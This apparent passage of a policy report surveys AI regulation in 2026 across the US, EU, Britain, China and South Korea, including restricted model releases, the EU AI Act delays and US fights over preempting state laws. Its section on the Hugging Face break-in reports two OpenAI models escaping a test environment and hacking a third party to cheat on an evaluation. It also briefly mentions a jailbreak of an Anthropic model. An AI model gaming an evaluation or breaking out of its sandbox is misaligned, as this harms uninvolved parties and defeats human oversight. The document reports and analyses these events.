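On 2 June, twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed a nearly identical order. It shortened the government's access and, as BGR noted, gave the commerce secretary a formal role in consultations. The second change suggests that the dispute between agencies had to be settled as well as the one with industry.

Much of the White House order concerns defence against hackers. It told agencies to strengthen their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for government and companies to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and sought to give rural hospitals and community banks access to better tools. It also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. One section covers developers. It asked officials to design, within 60 days, a voluntary arrangement for early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and ruled out any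 mandatory licence.

A government that waits for each danger to appear will tend to write rules for the most recent one. Mythos's cyber capabilities prompted Trump's order, and the order's test for a "covered frontier model" considers only cyber capabilities. Biden's order had also covered models that could help someone make a biological weapon or that might escape human control.

### Two restricted releases

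On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with safeguards for general use. Three days later the company received a government directive under export-control law that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a related model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

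Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific reason. The company believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards, and argued that the method had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find too. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

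Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had acted on a report, apparently from Amazon, without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also found the motive hard to determine, because Anthropic and the Defense Department had been in open conflict since February, when the department began trying to have the company designated a risk to its supply chain.

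The legal basis was also weak. Export controls cover goods and technology that reach foreigners, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review calls them a strained fit for a model that answers questions online. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights and given the administration a sounder way to do what it now wanted, but Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded it in May 2025.

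The models were offline for 18 days. A model earning $5 billion a year, the figure used earlier for a hypothetical developer, would have lost about $247 million in sales over that period, equal to 247 maximum fines under SB 53. The administration, which had threatened to sue states over burdensome AI laws, had imposed a far larger cost than California's law was likely to.

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 companies received access the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it had limited the preview at the government's request.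 It objected to the process becoming permanent, but said cooperation was the quickest route to a wide release.

That release came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and after further tests by the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a "green light" from the administration, but a White House official disputed the phrase and said that companies alone decide when to release their models.

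The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the system is voluntary only in name, because OpenAI had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market. The Center, a think tank close to the Democrats, has no proof of what OpenAI's managers were thinking, but its inference is persuasive. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still secret in mid-October. Conner also wrote the Center's critique, so the two pieces give one person's view, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also complained in July of "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

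Sacks had warned in May that testing would become licensing, and within weeks it more or less had, at the government's discretion. This fits poorly with the idea that investment and rivalry make governments leave AI alone. Rivalry was even the reason for the restrictions, since officials feared that foreign militaries and spies, including China's, would use the models to find flaws in American software, as DW reported. The restrictions fit better with the view that visible danger revives demand for control. But Kahn notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 received less scrutiny that spring than Mythos, although OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute judged it almost as capable. Publicity and politics seem to have mattered along with capability.

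### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and testing resources. Fortune (2026) reported that they did so to cheat on an internal evaluation, and that one was GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, released twelve days earlier. The other was a stronger, unreleased model.

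No human attacker had directed the break-in, and the victim was a company with no part in the test. The incident therefore came closer than any earlier public case to the loss of control that safety researchers had warned about. It also exposed a gap in the new federal arrangements. Officials had concentrated on who could use a model after its release, but this harm began during a test inside a laboratory.

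The AI Kill Switch Act appeared in Congress two days after the disclosure (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Its sponsors were Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. The bill would require leading developers to build a way to shut their models down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). SB 1047 also contained a shutdown requirement, which was among the provisions that developers attacked in 2024. Two days is too little time to draft such a bill from nothing, so the sponsors probably already had the idea and the incident gave them an occasion to propose it.

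On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got round their safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner (letter in House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent separate demands in September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

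Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Hawley proposed making developers liable for damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it". Even after a break-in by an American model, the senators split over whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. An advocacy group had meanwhile sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar its agents from other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless but accepted that the breach was serious.

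Hawley's case is weak evidence that the incident changed minds, because he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory federal evaluation of advanced models a year earlier. Better evidence would be a legislator who opposed safety rules before July and supported them afterwards.

### Executives ask for caution and Trump declines

Two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called in September for slower AI development, Trump rejected the idea. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The heads of three leading developers were, for once, asking for more restraint than the president would accept, so their money can't explain his answer in any simple way. However, other rich men, including Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, were playing down the danger.

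On 29 September Trump gave the executives lunch at the White House and announced a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of AI systems. That day he promised never to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Zuckerberg had reportedly suggested the accord at a state dinner for Xi Jinping and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign.

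The accord replaced a plan that might have been firmer. In August the administration had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation through which leading developers would police one another. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the plan had run into trouble. The companies helped to write the promise they made in the accord, which was the president's response ten weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure.

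### Resignations and subpoenas

Some of the sharpest warnings that autumn came from AI companies' own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left that company soon afterwards and called its culture "broken". On 9 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns.

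People who give up well-paid jobs to warn of a danger are more credible than people who are paid to warn of it. But legislators can learn from a resignation only that an insider is afraid, not which rule would help. These departures led to no law or order in 2026.

The FTC's inquiry was more forceful. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. It sought records on safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The inquiry had begun in the summer, so the autumn resignations can't have caused it.

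Under existing law, the FTC can act against companies that mislead or unfairly injure consumers, which may include developers that exaggerate how safe their models are. It is harder for the FTC to act against a developer that candidly describes a dangerous model, and SB 53 has a similar weakness.

### Data centres and jobs

Data centres provoked the most forceful restrictions. By July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who had scaled back the RAISE Act seven months earlier, was associated with a one-year ban on AI construction. The *Washington Examiner* criticised the ban in a video. In November, voters in ten states rejected data centres in nearly every local measure on the ballot.

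These bans suggest that money does not decide everything. Halting construction threatens much more investment than requiring companies to publish a safety plan, but politicians and voters adopted restrictions anyway. A data centre's neighbours can also act through a county vote, where a company gains little by calling the president.

Fear of losing work is more widespread than any local grievance, but it has produced fewer rules. In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a law requiring large employers to report the jobs they cut because of AI, which would count the losses but not prevent them. The Center for American Progress warns that rules for frontier models alone won't settle public distrust, and it is right that the grievances differ. But politicians who court voters angry about electricity bills or layoffs may find it easier to support tests of frontier models,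 because the companies that would object are already unpopular.

### The bills before Congress

Every federal bill on catastrophic risk was still a proposal in early December 2026. The main ones were the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The FRONTIER Act was before Congress by August, and its sponsors have since revised it. The Center for American Progress sees both it and the Kill Switch Act as early attempts to decide when a government may restrict a model and what should limit that power. The Center wants any restriction to require public disclosure and court review, and possibly to let Congress overturn it by vote. After the action against Anthropic, which came in a letter on a Friday afternoon, a developer might well prefer a law of that kind. The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, so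 nobody can yet estimate what it would cost or whom it would bind.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Reason* magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal department for AI. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Of these proposals, the superintelligence ban is the most vulnerable to the argument about competition with China, because it would stop American research outright without restricting China's.

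The timing of each bill suggests what prompted it. The Kill Switch Act was clearly a response to the Hugging Face disclosure. The FRONTIER Act followed four months in which Mythos, the export-control directive and the GPT-5.6 restrictions had all drawn attention to the same gap in the law, so alarm about capability and alarm about presidential power may both have prompted it. The superintelligence ban came in the same month that executives were calling for a slowdown and a prominent resignation was in the news, though Sanders had attacked the industry long before. The cases of injured children and deepfake victims, which did the most to produce the laws of 2025, had little to do with any of these three bills.

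These bills were introduced before the midterms, so the result could not have inspired them, although their sponsors knew the elections were coming. The result changed who decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote. Smith thinks this could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. The sponsors will first have to reintroduce their bills, because any that have not become law will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

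## Do money and rivalry have the same effect outside the United States?

The United States has both the largest AI industry and the most direct rivalry with China, so it is rarely possible to tell the two motives apart in American decisions. Other governments have different stakes. If money and rivalry drive opposition to safety rules, a government with no frontier developer to protect should find such rules easier to pass and keep. The European Union fits that prediction fairly well, but Britain does not. Its best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google, yet Britain still has no law on frontier models.

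### How Europe passed the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The proposal borrowed the approach of product safety law, under which makers of lifts, toys and medical devices must meet common requirements before selling them. The act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, puts duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing, and leaves most others alone.

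No large AI disaster prompted the proposal for the EU's AI Act, though Europeans had seen algorithms do harm. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring system, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Cases like this help explain the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not its chapter on general-purpose models, which the Parliament and the member states added later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. That chapter is a clear case of anticipatory regulation, and it survived late objections from France, Germany and Italy.

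The EU AI Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model weights. They do not need permission to release a model.

The timing probably helped, because the bill was already well advanced when investment in AI took off. Opponents had to remove text from it, which is harder than persuading a government not to start legislating. And most of the companies that would have to obey the frontier chapter were American.

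### Who gained from the delays?

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on Europe's competitiveness. He pointed out that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European, and listed the AI Act among the rules that burdened innovators. His main remedy was extra investment of up to €800 billion a year, but critics of the act took up his criticism of regulation.

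Pressure on the EU's AI Act grew in 2025. In the spring, American diplomats objected to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June, and in July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, replied that there would be "no stop the clock". In August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. By November France and Germany were backing a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

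In the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers instead blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Companies can't easily show that they meet standards that haven't been written. The European Parliament records that the standards bodies did miss deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the high-risk standards by October 2026.

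Late standards explain only part of the package. Lawmakers also moved machinery out of the act's main rules and into a separate machinery law, softened the duty to train staff in AI, and extended small-company concessions to mid-sized firms. Disagreement over regulated products delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Machinery is a large industry in Europe, especially in Germany, so its makers had a strong interest in the outcome and governments willing to listen.

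The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, such as the one on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties, and most of the act's other rules |
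| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing (16 months late) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (a year late) |

The package did not remove or delay the duties on frontier developers. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict them and fine their developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer with yearly revenue of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the maximum under California's SB 53.

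The European Commission has enforced the AI Act cautiously. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after several incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed as a result. Campaigners were still urging it to move on to evaluations and fines (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

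The European Union delayed the rules that burden its own manufacturers, banks and employers, and kept the ones that mainly burden American developers. A general fear of falling behind should have weakened both sets of rules, so the difference supports the money explanation more than the rivalry one. But the difference may have had nothing to do with money, because general-purpose developers already had a code of practice to follow, which made missing standards a weaker reason to delay their rules.

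Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act overregulates and dismisses the changes as mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. The European retreat was mild compared with Washington's repeal of the Biden order. The same package also created the new ban on sexual images, which applies to companies that sell an image generator without reasonable safeguards when such misuse is foreseeable. The ban therefore reaches further than America's Take It Down Act. Harm with identifiable victims led to a stricter rule even in a law meant to reduce burdens.

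### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won Britain's 2024 election after promising in its manifesto "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the intention in vaguer words in that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, but no bill followed. In January 2025 ministers published a plan for growth through AI, and in February they renamed the AI Safety Institute. *The Guardian* reported that month that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration.

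The word "security" in the institute's new name suggests defence against criminals and hostile states, which is easier to support in Washington than a restraint on American companies. The new name seems to have changed the government's arguments more than the institute's research. The institute's researchers kept studying whether people could lose control of AI, and in November 2026 they told the prime minister that current safety methods had "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

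By then, calls for a law had returned. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 members of Parliament asked Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, to support a ban on superintelligence, and that the government declined. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had in effect already banned it, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law stood in the way. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer who thought Narayan had overstated copyright law, since a developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit but hardly ever a prosecution.

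Narayan's argument also weakens the economic case against regulation. If nobody can build a frontier model in Britain, a law on frontier models would cost British developers almost nothing. The better objection is that such a law might achieve little, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges this in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), but still lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of any legal power to inspect models, require incident reports or halt a release.

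The British government preferred to work through a bill on cybersecurity. In October it promised to look at how the bill could help identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026), and Narayan said ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). Then hackers, probably using AI tools, attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham ordered a review of every department's defences and repeated his promise to pass the bill (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The bill puts duties on hospitals, utilities and data centres, the likely targets of an attack, but does little about AI developers. On 1 December the government had still not committed to new AI laws (Khan, *The UK Is Dangerously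 Unprepared For AI*, 2026).

Fear of falling behind can therefore weaken rules even where the local industry is small, though the fear differs from that in the United States. Britain has no lead in AI to protect, but it wants good relations with the American government and investment from American companies, which promised £31 billion during Trump's state visit in September 2025. The evidence that these hopes stopped Britain's AI bill is mainly timing and one newspaper's sources, so it is suggestive at best.

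### What governments wrote together

Joint statements bind nobody, but they show what governments were willing to sign.

| Text | What governments wrote about risk | Who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct, October 2023 | Developers should test for help with weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication | The G7 countries and the EU |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU |
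| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Governments should help define thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI should be safe and trustworthy, with no mention of catastrophe | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| G7 statement, June 2025 | Little, since the text is mostly about adoption, energy and small businesses | The G7 countries and the EU |
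| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Security is one theme among seven, with only voluntary measures | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The summits have clearly moved away from catastrophic risk, and in at least one case the shift fits the money explanation. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI. But many of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi build no frontier models and care more about getting access to them, so part of the shift reflects new participants rather than a change of mind among the earlier ones. Britain complained that the Paris text was too weak on national security, which does not suggest that it opposed strict rules.

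The dangers of AI returned to the international agenda in the second half of 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Finland and Norway had proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, and that 20 other countries had signed up and the EU had backed the idea. Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people would keep control of AI and independent experts would check developers' work. Trump has called the existential risk from AI a "hoax", so a G20 text on the subject may be as mild as the one from New Delhi.

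### What China regulates

China regulated AI earlier than the United States, and in more detail. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can influence public opinion have had to register them with the internet regulator and let users turn personalised recommendations off. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023. The generative AI measures of August 2023 require developers of chatbots and image generators offered to the public to use lawful training data, prevent content that the Communist Party considers subversive and, if a service could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry a visible label, a hidden one in the file's data, or both.

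These rules are binding, but they were written mainly to control information. The 2023 measures exempt research and development, as well as services that are not open to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a developer who trained a model with dangerous hacking abilities and tested it privately. They also do not cover people abroad who download a Chinese model's weights, which worries the British committee because nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. The rules would probably not have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which began inside a laboratory, though Chinese law punishes hacking in other ways.

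Chinese officials address catastrophic risk in a governance framework they updated in September 2025. It covers loss of control over AI and AI help with biological or chemical weapons, but companies don't have to follow it. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out of the 2025 plan.

Intense rivalry did not keep Beijing from regulating something its leaders cared about, which contradicts the crude version of the China argument, that China does nothing while America restricts itself. Chinese developers stayed within months of American ones while filing algorithms and waiting for security assessments. They might have moved faster without those duties, but the duties clearly did not stop them.

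A more careful defender of the argument can reply that China regulates what its chatbots say but not frontier research, so its rules don't show that it would accept limits on research. That reply is sound for limits on research, but it doesn't justify opposing requirements to publish safety plans or report incidents, because China already puts comparable burdens on its own companies for other reasons.

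### South Korea's cheap law

South Korea's National Assembly passed a broad AI law in December 2024 by 260 of 264 votes, three weeks after the president briefly imposed martial law and at a time when the parties agreed on little else. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 under a new president, Lee Jae-myung, who wants to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

Much of South Korea's AI law promotes the industry, with support for research and data centres. It also requires companies to label generative AI, manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring, and assess the safety of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Officials said at the start that no model yet met all the conditions for the safety assessment. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any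 fines for at least a year.

South Korea legislated despite its AI ambitions, which counts against the idea that any country in a race will refuse rules. Those ambitions may well have kept the law's fines low. Californian legislators made a similar bargain when they scaled back SB 53, although their maximum fine is still about 50 times South Korea's.

### Five governments compared

The investment figures below come from Stanford's AI Index and cover private money in 2024. They leave out state funding, which matters most in China.

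| | Private AI investment | Perceived rivalry | Disasters by December 2026 | Direction of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $109 billion | Lead over China | None large | Federal reporting duties repealed, state transparency laws passed, voluntary testing since 2026 |
| European Union | $2.6 billion in France, $2.0 billion in Germany | Falling behind America and China | None large | Frontier duties kept, product rules delayed |
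| United Kingdom | $4.5 billion | Losing investment and American goodwill | None large | Frontier bill promised in 2024 and never introduced |
| China | $9.3 billion | Catching up with America | None large | Binding rules on content, none on catastrophic risk |
| South Korea | $1.3 billion | Reaching the top three | None large | Broad law with small fines |

No government in the table has had a large AI disaster, so the lack of one can't explain why their rules differ. Rivalry also explains little of the difference. All five governments worry about their place in an AI race, but their policies range from fines of 3 per cent of turnover to no frontier law.

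Money fits the pattern somewhat better than rivalry does. Private AI investment was about 0.37 per cent of GDP in the United States and 0.12 per cent in Britain, against 0.07 per cent in South Korea and 0.05 per cent in China. The United States and Britain are also the only two of the four without a national law aimed at AI developers. But if the two countries without such a law were chosen at random, they would be the two with the highest investment shares one time in six, so this match is too weak to support a theory.

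The cases aren't independent of one another either. The US government put pressure on the European Union and Britain, Korean legislators borrowed from the EU's AI Act, and the same few American developers lobby most of these governments. Britain and the EU also differ in ways the table omits. The EU has about 450 million people, a market that no developer wants to leave. It had also passed its law before the backlash came, whereas Britain would have had to pass a new one during it.

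The European Union allows a clearer test because its 27 governments took positions on the same omnibus. Researchers could check whether the governments that pushed hardest to exempt machinery were those whose economies depend on it most, and whether countries with AI start-ups asked for weaker duties on general-purpose models than countries without them.

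## What else could explain the opposition?

Many opponents of AI safety rules give reasons that don't involve profit or competition with China. They dislike regulation in general, distrust the people asking for it, doubt the danger, or think a bill is badly written. Some of these reasons are alternative explanations for the opposition, but people with economic or strategic motives use others to win support, as when a company pays for advertisements about confusing state laws.

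An objection is probably a separate cause from economic and strategic stakes if people held it before the 2023 investment boom, or if they maintain it against the wishes of their own party and its donors. The fight over preemption is a useful test because it divided people who usually agree.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 a House committee approved a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause covered AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, and set no federal rules to replace the state laws. The House passed it as part of Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

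Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, had argued for such a measure a few days before the committee vote. Legislators, mostly in the states, had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months. If several states copied New York's RAISE Act, which then required yearly inspections, a developer might need different auditors in different states. Frazier and Thierer thought that small companies and open-source developers would suffer most, and that the United States would lose ground to China. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, also stressed the cost to small businesses.

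Congress has paused regulation of new industries before. Frazier and Thierer cite a 1998 law against special internet taxes and a 2004 law that held back some rules on commercial spaceflight. Congress made the internet tax ban permanent in 2016, and the spaceflight pause runs until 2028, so these precedents also give opponents of a pause on AI regulation a reason to fear that it will last.

The Senate's version made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money (Cantwell, 2025, *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*). Senator Marsha Blackburn then agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate backer, to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, including those protecting children. But the exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals,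 130 organisations warned that this wording could still block child-safety laws. Cruz would not remove the wording, and Blackburn abandoned the deal.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip out the moratorium. That margin overstates the opposition. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear the moratorium would fail. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed the whole spending bill, voted to keep it. Public opposition before the vote is a more useful measure. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025) reports that at least four Republicans, including Blackburn, had publicly opposed the moratorium by the previous night. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats and the Democrats were united, so four defections were enough to defeat it.

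The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, and Trump's advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

### Why Republican governors refused

Four days before the vote, 17 Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. They praised the rest of Trump's bill, but they did not want to lose laws their states had passed. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI. The governors also objected that Congress had buried such a large change in a spending bill without public debate.

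They agreed that AI was the next front in industrial competition with China, but said America "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people". Politicians can evidently take that competition seriously and still reject a measure that others justify by citing it.

State politicians also stood to lose power, regardless of their views on AI. Dan Knodl, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, told Congress not to "put handcuffs on the laboratories that the states are", Pluribus News reported. Some Republican senators worried that the moratorium would put popular internet grants at risk, according to Axios (2025). Other opponents distrusted large technology companies. Arkansas's governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the vote by writing "This is how you take on big tech!", The Markup (2025) reported.

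None of the 17 governors ran a state where a leading frontier developer had its headquarters, so defying the industry probably did them little harm at home, which fits the money explanation. But they did not mention catastrophic risk in their letter. They left room for frontier safety laws in California and New York by opposing preemption, but that does not mean they supported those laws.

### How much of a patchwork was there?

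Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, checked the claim about conflicting state laws for the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group. Of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, 219 had become law by August. States that Trump won in 2024 passed 136 of their 448 bills, or about 30 per cent, against 13 per cent elsewhere. This does not suggest that Democratic states were imposing AI rules on everyone else. Winters and Weiland found 56 bills with rules that apply broadly to private companies, of which six had passed.

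August was too early for a final judgment, because California and New York adopted their frontier laws later that year. But the two laws impose similar main duties. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour limit will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline.

A patchwork of state laws could make audits more expensive, but the added cost depends more on how far the laws conflict than on how many there are. If one audit costs $20 million, as assumed earlier, ten states with incompatible standards could raise the total to $200 million. If all ten accepted the same audit, the total would stay at $20 million.

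Someone who objected only to conflicting laws should be willing to accept a strict national standard. Some supporters of the moratorium did want federal rules. The IAPP notes that Senator Todd Young hoped a pause would force Congress to write them, and that he favoured a shorter pause. Sam Altman asked the Senate for one federal framework that was "light-touch", so he wanted fewer duties as well as a single set of rules.

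### An executive order and its exceptions

That November, House Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Trump backed them, but Josh Hawley, Sanders and other prominent Republicans objected again, according to a news report reposted by the blog spiegelstuff (2025). Congress did not pass a preemption law, and on 11 December Trump signed an order instead.

In his executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump complained that state laws formed a patchwork, forced "ideological bias" into models and regulated companies beyond state borders. He presented such laws as an obstacle to winning a race against America's adversaries. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so Trump relied on lawsuits, grant conditions and federal agencies. He directed the FTC, for example, to explain when its ban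 on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The order's exceptions protect state laws less than they seem to. Trump exempted child safety, most rules on data centres, and the states' own use of AI, but only from the legislation his advisers were to propose. The new task force at the Justice Department could still sue over a child-safety law. Trump also told officials to look for state laws that might violate free speech by requiring developers to disclose information. SB 53, a transparency law, could be one of them.

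### Colorado, Minnesota and the courts

Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over a law against "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions such as lending and hiring. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, its first intervention against a state AI law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). In the department's announcement, one official attacked "woke DEI ideology", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion policies, and another cited the AI race (Justice Department, 2026).

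The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because the law required companies to prevent unintended racial disparities but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Its complaint did not mention any effect on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The administration's first court challenge therefore relied on an objection to diversity policy rather than the patchwork argument, which is good evidence that ideology is a separate motive for opposing discrimination rules.

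Conservative objections to "woke AI" are weaker evidence about why people oppose frontier safety rules. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wants federal law to distinguish child-safety and transparency rules from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". Other conservatives have been less careful to separate different kinds of rules. After the moratorium failed, Cruz blamed groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI", although many Republican officials had also opposed the moratorium. Biden had made the subjects easier to confuse by covering both civil rights and reports on frontier models in the same executive order.

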